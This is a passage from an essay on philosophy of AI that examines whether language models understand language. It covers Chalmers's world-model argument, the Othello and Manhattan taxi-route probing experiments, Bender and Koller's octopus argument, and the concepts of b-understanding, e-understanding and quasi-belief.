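1. Neural networks can, at least in principle, have deep and robust world models.
2. In the long run, networks with such models will predict text better than networks without them.
3. So if training reduces prediction error far enough, over a broad enough range of possible networks, it should produce world models.

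In the slides of the address, Chalmers goes further than in the article and concludes that enough optimisation should also lead to thought and understanding. He lists three possibilities that would block this conclusion: no neural network algorithm can support thought; algorithms that don't think predict text at least as well as those that do; or the best algorithms exist but training can't find them. Searle would accept the first. For world models, the serious possibilities are that a network can predict well without one or that training fails to find one, and researchers can test for both.

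### Othello

Chalmers's main evidence that world models do arise is an experiment with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million random legal games. It saw only sequences of moves such as "A4", not the rules or the board. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when one of the four possible opening moves was left out of the training games.

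Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the model by training a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained model.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also changed the activity until the probe read one square differently, then let the model continue. If the model was using this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. It did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its old predictions. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so it is hard to attribute the result to memorised sequences. A simpler, linear probe had failed, but *Emergent Linear Representations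 in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation of the board in the same model.

### Taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove a result close to the second step of Chalmers's argument. It applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as a board game or a street map. If a model is always right about which next steps are possible in such a world, it can produce every possible sequence and no impossible ones, and in that sense it has recovered the world.

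Near-perfect accuracy guarantees much less about what a program keeps track of than perfect accuracy does. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board will still choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained models on routes, each written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with slightly varied street lengths, and some from random walks. All gave legal routes for at least 96% of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

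They then checked whether the models treated the map consistently. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. Routes that lead to different situations should differ in what they allow. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same situation, same continuations (1 = perfect) | Different situations told apart (1 = perfect) | Legal routes with 10% random detours |
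|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, varied | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets with impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When Vafa and colleagues added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips in following a good map don't explain the model's errors. A probe could read the current intersection from all three trained models, including this one, more than 90% of the time, so a successful probe alone is weak evidence of a coherent world model.

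Vafa and colleagues also retested the Othello models. The one trained on random games did well, even when they forced it into unusual moves, but the one trained on championship games did badly. In both Othello and driving, training on random data produced better world models than training on skilled play or efficient routes, probably because random data covers situations that experts avoid. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent descriptions alike.

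These results make it plausible that a system can predict very well with a poor world model, which is close to Chalmers's second way out. They don't show that this will remain true as networks improve. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi test with 48 layers instead of 12, in a model of about the same size, and found that the extra depth helped substantially. This fits Chalmers's condition that training must search a broad enough range of networks. The paper also used trips that didn't require planning further ahead than the training routes did, because a model that plans badly can look as if it has a bad map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the taxi routes to test models that learn to predict several tokens at once. Both papers change the training to get more coherent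 world models, so their authors evidently don't expect ordinary next-token prediction to be enough. Chalmers says that the world models in language models often seem fragile, and that whether robust ones are already present is an empirical question.

### World models and reference

Having a world model is different from having words that refer to the world. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves relations (a homomorphism). By that standard, the mirrored subway is as good a world model as the correct one, although it attaches every name to the wrong station. Similarly, a program generated the random Othello games and nobody played them on a board, so the model learned to track a board in detail even though there was no actual board for "A4" to be about. Conversely, Luke's text message referred to Peano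 even though Luke knew almost nothing about him.

Chalmers's two replies therefore address different questions. A learner can infer from text how stations are related, and if deference works for language models, the history of the name "Prince St" can make it refer to one station and not its mirror image. A model with both would have an accurate map with labels that referred to the right places, but it still might not recognise Prince St if it arrived there.

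## What "understanding" means and where the disagreement was left

Part of this dispute is about the word "understand", as Chalmers expected from the start. In July 2020 he wrote one of the nine short pieces in *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues), published on the philosophy site Daily Nous. He thought GPT-3 had at least a weak form of intelligence, if intelligence is measured by behaviour. He was open to its being conscious, since he is open to consciousness in a worm with 302 neurons. He didn't think it looked much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text, and he compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. He then wrote that "the big question is understanding", and left that question open.

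Chalmers's doubt in 2020 was close to the argument he later attacked. He wrote that GPT-3 did many things that would require understanding in a person, but that it "never really connects its words to perception and action". He asked whether such a system could really understand happiness and anger just by making statistical connections. By January 2023 he had decided that a lack of senses doesn't rule out understanding in general. He had also suspected in 2020 that GPT-3 and its successors would force us to "fragment and re-engineer our concepts of understanding", and much of what he has said since is an attempt to do that.

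Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point in the same collection. She thought it was hard to say whether GPT-3 understands language without a more precise account of what understanding is. Chalmers and his opponents later disagreed about whether understanding requires a model to be able to refer to the world and whether it requires data other than text.

### Behaving and experiencing as if one understands

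On 24 March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate on the second of Askell's questions, titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Yann LeCun of NYU and Meta argued for "yes", with Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning, both of NYU. Chalmers argued for "no", with Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ellie Pavlick, who had co-written the study in which GPT-3 labelled directions on small grids. Neither Bender nor Koller took part. In his slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023), Chalmers presents them as holding that language models lack sensory grounding and so lack understanding. He thus recasts their objection about missing evidence as one about missing senses, as he had in his presidential address.

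Near the end of the slides, Chalmers suggests that the question calls for "conceptual engineering (not just software engineering!)" and offers two new concepts. He defines *b-understanding* as behaving as if one understands and *e-understanding* as experiencing as if one understands. He thinks current language models may b-understand without e-understanding. He then asks whether, beyond that, they *really* understand, and replies that "at some point this becomes a verbal question".

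People can also have one kind of understanding without the other. A hotel clerk who has memorised the right responses to every common request in Finnish b-understands those requests, perhaps with no sense of what they mean. Someone half awake can e-understand a sentence that seems profound but is actually nonsense. Both definitions contain the words "as if", so a person can meet either one and still get the meaning wrong.

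Bender and Koller care about getting the meaning right, since they define understanding an expression as recovering the speaker's intent. The octopus b-understands A as long as the conversation stays on sunsets, and they wrote the story to show that b-understanding isn't enough. They say nothing about what the octopus experiences. So somebody could accept everything Chalmers says about b-understanding and e-understanding and still not know whether the octopus has learned what "coconut" means.

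Avoiding the word "understand" helps show how much of the dispute is verbal. Two people might agree about how a model behaves, whether it has experiences, and how its internal states are connected with coconuts. If they still argue about whether it "understands" the word "coconut", they are arguing about English, and Chalmers is right that there is nothing further to discover. But Bender and Koller's main claim can be stated without the word "understand". They say that text alone gives a learner no way to connect "coconut" with anything outside language, which is true or false whatever the connection is called.

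Chalmers closed his part of the debate with four questions and very short answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do language models need sensory grounding for thinking and understanding? | No |
| Do they need it for some sorts of thinking and understanding? | Yes |
| Do they need it for good enough performance on cognitive tasks? | No |
| Do current language models understand? | Mu |

"Mu" is a reply from Zen Buddhism that rejects the question instead of answering it. Chalmers bases the first "no" on his argument that pure thinkers are possible, and his "yes" covers things like redness and riding a bike.

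Chalmers supports the second "no" by comparing pure language models with multimodal ones. Before large language models, he says, one would have expected systems trained on images as well as text to reason better, even on text-only tests. By 2023, the added training had given a small boost in some cases and none in others. Chalmers takes this as at least some evidence against *sensism*, the eighteenth-century view of Diderot and Condillac that there is no cognition without sensation. The results count against anyone who predicted that text-only systems would fail such tests. But a sensist who made no such prediction can reply that neither kind of model thinks, and that equal scores only show how well a system can do on these tests without thinking.

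"Mu" is a sensible answer to people who ask whether ChatGPT understands without having a particular meaning of "understands" in mind. It works less well as an answer to Bender and Koller, who defined the word. Under their definition the question has an answer, and Chalmers would have to say either that the answer is yes or that the definition is bad.

Chalmers returned to the subject in a talk for the Université du Québec à Montréal on 10 June 2024, *Stochastic Parrots or Emergent Reasoners* (UQAM, 2024). His abstract contrasts people who call language models stochastic parrots, or "mere imitators who can't understand", with people who think reasoning and understanding may emerge in these models. He proposes to analyse the arguments for each view and to distinguish varieties of "understanding" that models may or may not have. He also connects the issue to AI consciousness, and through that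 to whether AI systems have moral status. This is one reason to keep the varieties apart. If a system's moral status depends on what it experiences, e-understanding could bear on it, while evidence that the system has matched words with objects such as coconuts might not.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers later took roughly the same approach to belief that b-understanding takes to understanding. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* starts from *interpretivism*, the view that a system believes something if we can interpret its behaviour that way. Roughly, the interpretation has to make sense of what the system does and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. When a language model works on a puzzle with you, it is natural to interpret it as wanting to help and as believing that its answer is the solution. If interpretivism is true, the model plausibly has that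 desire and that belief. But most philosophers think that real belief takes more than the right behaviour.

Chalmers keeps the definition but applies it to a new term, *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as believing that it is raining, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. He presents this as a stipulation about new words, so it leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs also has beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap" and need not involve any mental states. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, because we can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain layout and as wanting to cover the floor.

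Concepts that are easy to satisfy, such as quasi-belief, can be useful. An engineer may want to know whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, since this affects which commands it will use, and she can find out without a theory of belief.

The paper also returns to Chalmers's 2020 description of GPT-3 as a chameleon. He wrote then that we should perhaps look for agency in the systems GPT-3 could drive, not in GPT-3 itself. In the abstract of a talk with the same title as the paper, Chalmers (2026) argues that the things we talk to are "at least quasi-agents", each tied to the memory of a conversation. Different machines may process successive messages, but each machine receives the conversation so far, and he calls the resulting series a *thread*. On this view, two people who open separate conversations with the same model are talking to two quasi-agents.

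Congdon objects that these quasi-beliefs are too unstable to merit the term. If a prompt tells a model to act as a villain, he says, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" within a single thread. He thinks that if one prompt can do this, they are predictions of what fits the context rather than psychological states. Askell had noticed something similar in GPT-3, which would speak well of science if the prompt introduced the model as Sarah, who likes science, and badly if it introduced the model as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

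Chalmers anticipates the general worry and replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for interpretation to work, even if a model has no quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is inconsistent. The villain example is also weaker than it looks, because nobody concludes that an actor's beliefs have inverted when she plays a villain. We predict her behaviour best by interpreting her as believing that she is in a play. The same kind of interpretation works for a model that stops being a villain when the user ends the game. If the model doesn't stop, or if small changes in wording keep changing its opinions, Congdon has a point. His objection is therefore stronger for some models and subjects than for others.

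In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects instead that quasi-beliefs give "hollow" explanations that are psychological in name only. An AI system might have rich internal states unlike anything in human or animal psychology, and someone who looked only for quasi-beliefs could miss them. This is a fair warning against stopping at quasi-beliefs, but it isn't a reason to think the attributions are false, since Chalmers never offered them as a description of what goes on inside the system.

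None of this contradicts Bender and Koller. Until the bear arrives, A can interpret the octopus as believing that the catapult is a good idea, and such interpretations will predict its messages quite well. The octopus therefore has some quasi-beliefs, at least during that period. Chalmers can use such terms to describe what the octopus does without saying that it understands.

### Bender and Koller's later statements

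Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Koller had suggested writing the octopus paper as "the academic paper version" of what Bender kept repeating on Twitter, to put an end to the argument. "It did not put an end to it", Bender added. In the same article, Pavlick calls the period that followed the "understanding wars". Bender has continued to argue the case in public, for instance in a debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about whether chatbots really understand. Bubeck was lead author on a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum describes the debate in *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025).

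In her May 2026 post on the history of the phrase "stochastic parrots", Bender restated her view that the octopus argument stands. She also says that the phrase is a description of language models, not a hypothesis about them. If so, new capabilities shouldn't be treated as experimental results against it, much as a model that gives good bear advice shouldn't be treated as a refutation of the octopus argument. But a description can still be wrong. For example, the 2021 paper denies that such systems have any model of the world, which doesn't hold for the small network trained on Othello moves.

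In the same post, Bender describes understanding as a mapping from language to something outside language. This is simpler than the 2020 definition because it leaves out what speakers intend. She accepts that models trained on images and text may meet it in a very thin way, presumably because they connect the word "dog" with pictures of dogs. This concession is consistent with the octopus paper, which never covered such models. It matters more now than it would have in 2020 because, as DeVita notes, modern large language models learn from both text and images. Bender's definition therefore allows some understanding in many of the systems people now use, and the remaining disagreement is about how much.

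This definition of understanding is also easy to meet. A voice-controlled lamp that maps "on" to a closed circuit connects language with something outside it, so it would understand one word, in a very thin sense. Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief also applies to a very simple machine, the Roomba, but because of how it behaves rather than what its words are connected to. A pure language model of 2026 can behave in far more sophisticated ways than either machine and still, by Bender's definition, understand less than the lamp. This sounds absurd only if "understanding" means general competence with language rather than just the connection.

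Koller has said less in public. In an undated abstract for LUHME, a workshop on language understanding, he wrote that large language models are revolutionising his field and that he was "personally torn" on questions such as whether this is a good thing and whether the models will ever reliably tell truth from falsehood. He was firmer in the abstract of a 2026 lecture, *LLMs for language and reasoning* (Koller, 2026), where he says he will argue that the current way of training language models "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding". His group's page at Saarland University still directs readers to the octopus paper for thoughts on learning meaning from text.

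The 2020 thesis was that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. The 2026 wording rules out only *human-level* understanding, which leaves room for understanding at a lower level. Koller also writes that the models seem to encode "unprecedented amounts of knowledge about the world", though he finds this knowledge faulty and inconsistent. Chalmers has a similar view of their world models.

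In an abstract for the same workshop, Anders Søgaard, a professor of computer science and philosophy at Copenhagen, criticizes arguments of this type. He thinks it is a fallacy to say that language models cannot do one thing because people trained them to do another. The octopus argument doesn't commit this fallacy, because it is based on what the data lacks, not on the aim of the training. Søgaard also suggests that structural similarity may be enough for grounding. The mirror-image subway map is a problem for this suggestion, because it has exactly the same structure as the correct map.

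Chalmers and the two linguists have argued in separate papers and talks. Mandelkern and Linzen thank both Chalmers and Koller for comments on their paper about reference, and this seems to be the closest the two sides have come to a shared discussion.

### The two sides compared

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like this one to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Some of the differences between Chalmers and Bender do come from such disagreements, but on others the two are closer than their slogans suggest. On reference, they mostly argue about different things.

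| | Bender and Koller | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| What is understanding? | Recovering what a speaker intends (2020); for Bender in 2026, a mapping from language to something outside it | Several things, including b-understanding and e-understanding; past some point the question is verbal |
| Can text teach it? | Not by itself, though Bender allows that a little outside evidence could go a long way | Text doesn't settle what words mean, but it is evidence, and a good enough learner could use it |
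| Do the words that models use refer? | Not their main question; the 2021 paper denies that models use language with any reference to meaning | Possibly, by deference to the people who use the words; a lack of senses is no obstacle |
| What do multimodal models change? | They fall outside the octopus argument, and Bender allows that they may understand in a very thin way | They add sensing and perhaps perceptual understanding, but thinking in general doesn't need either |
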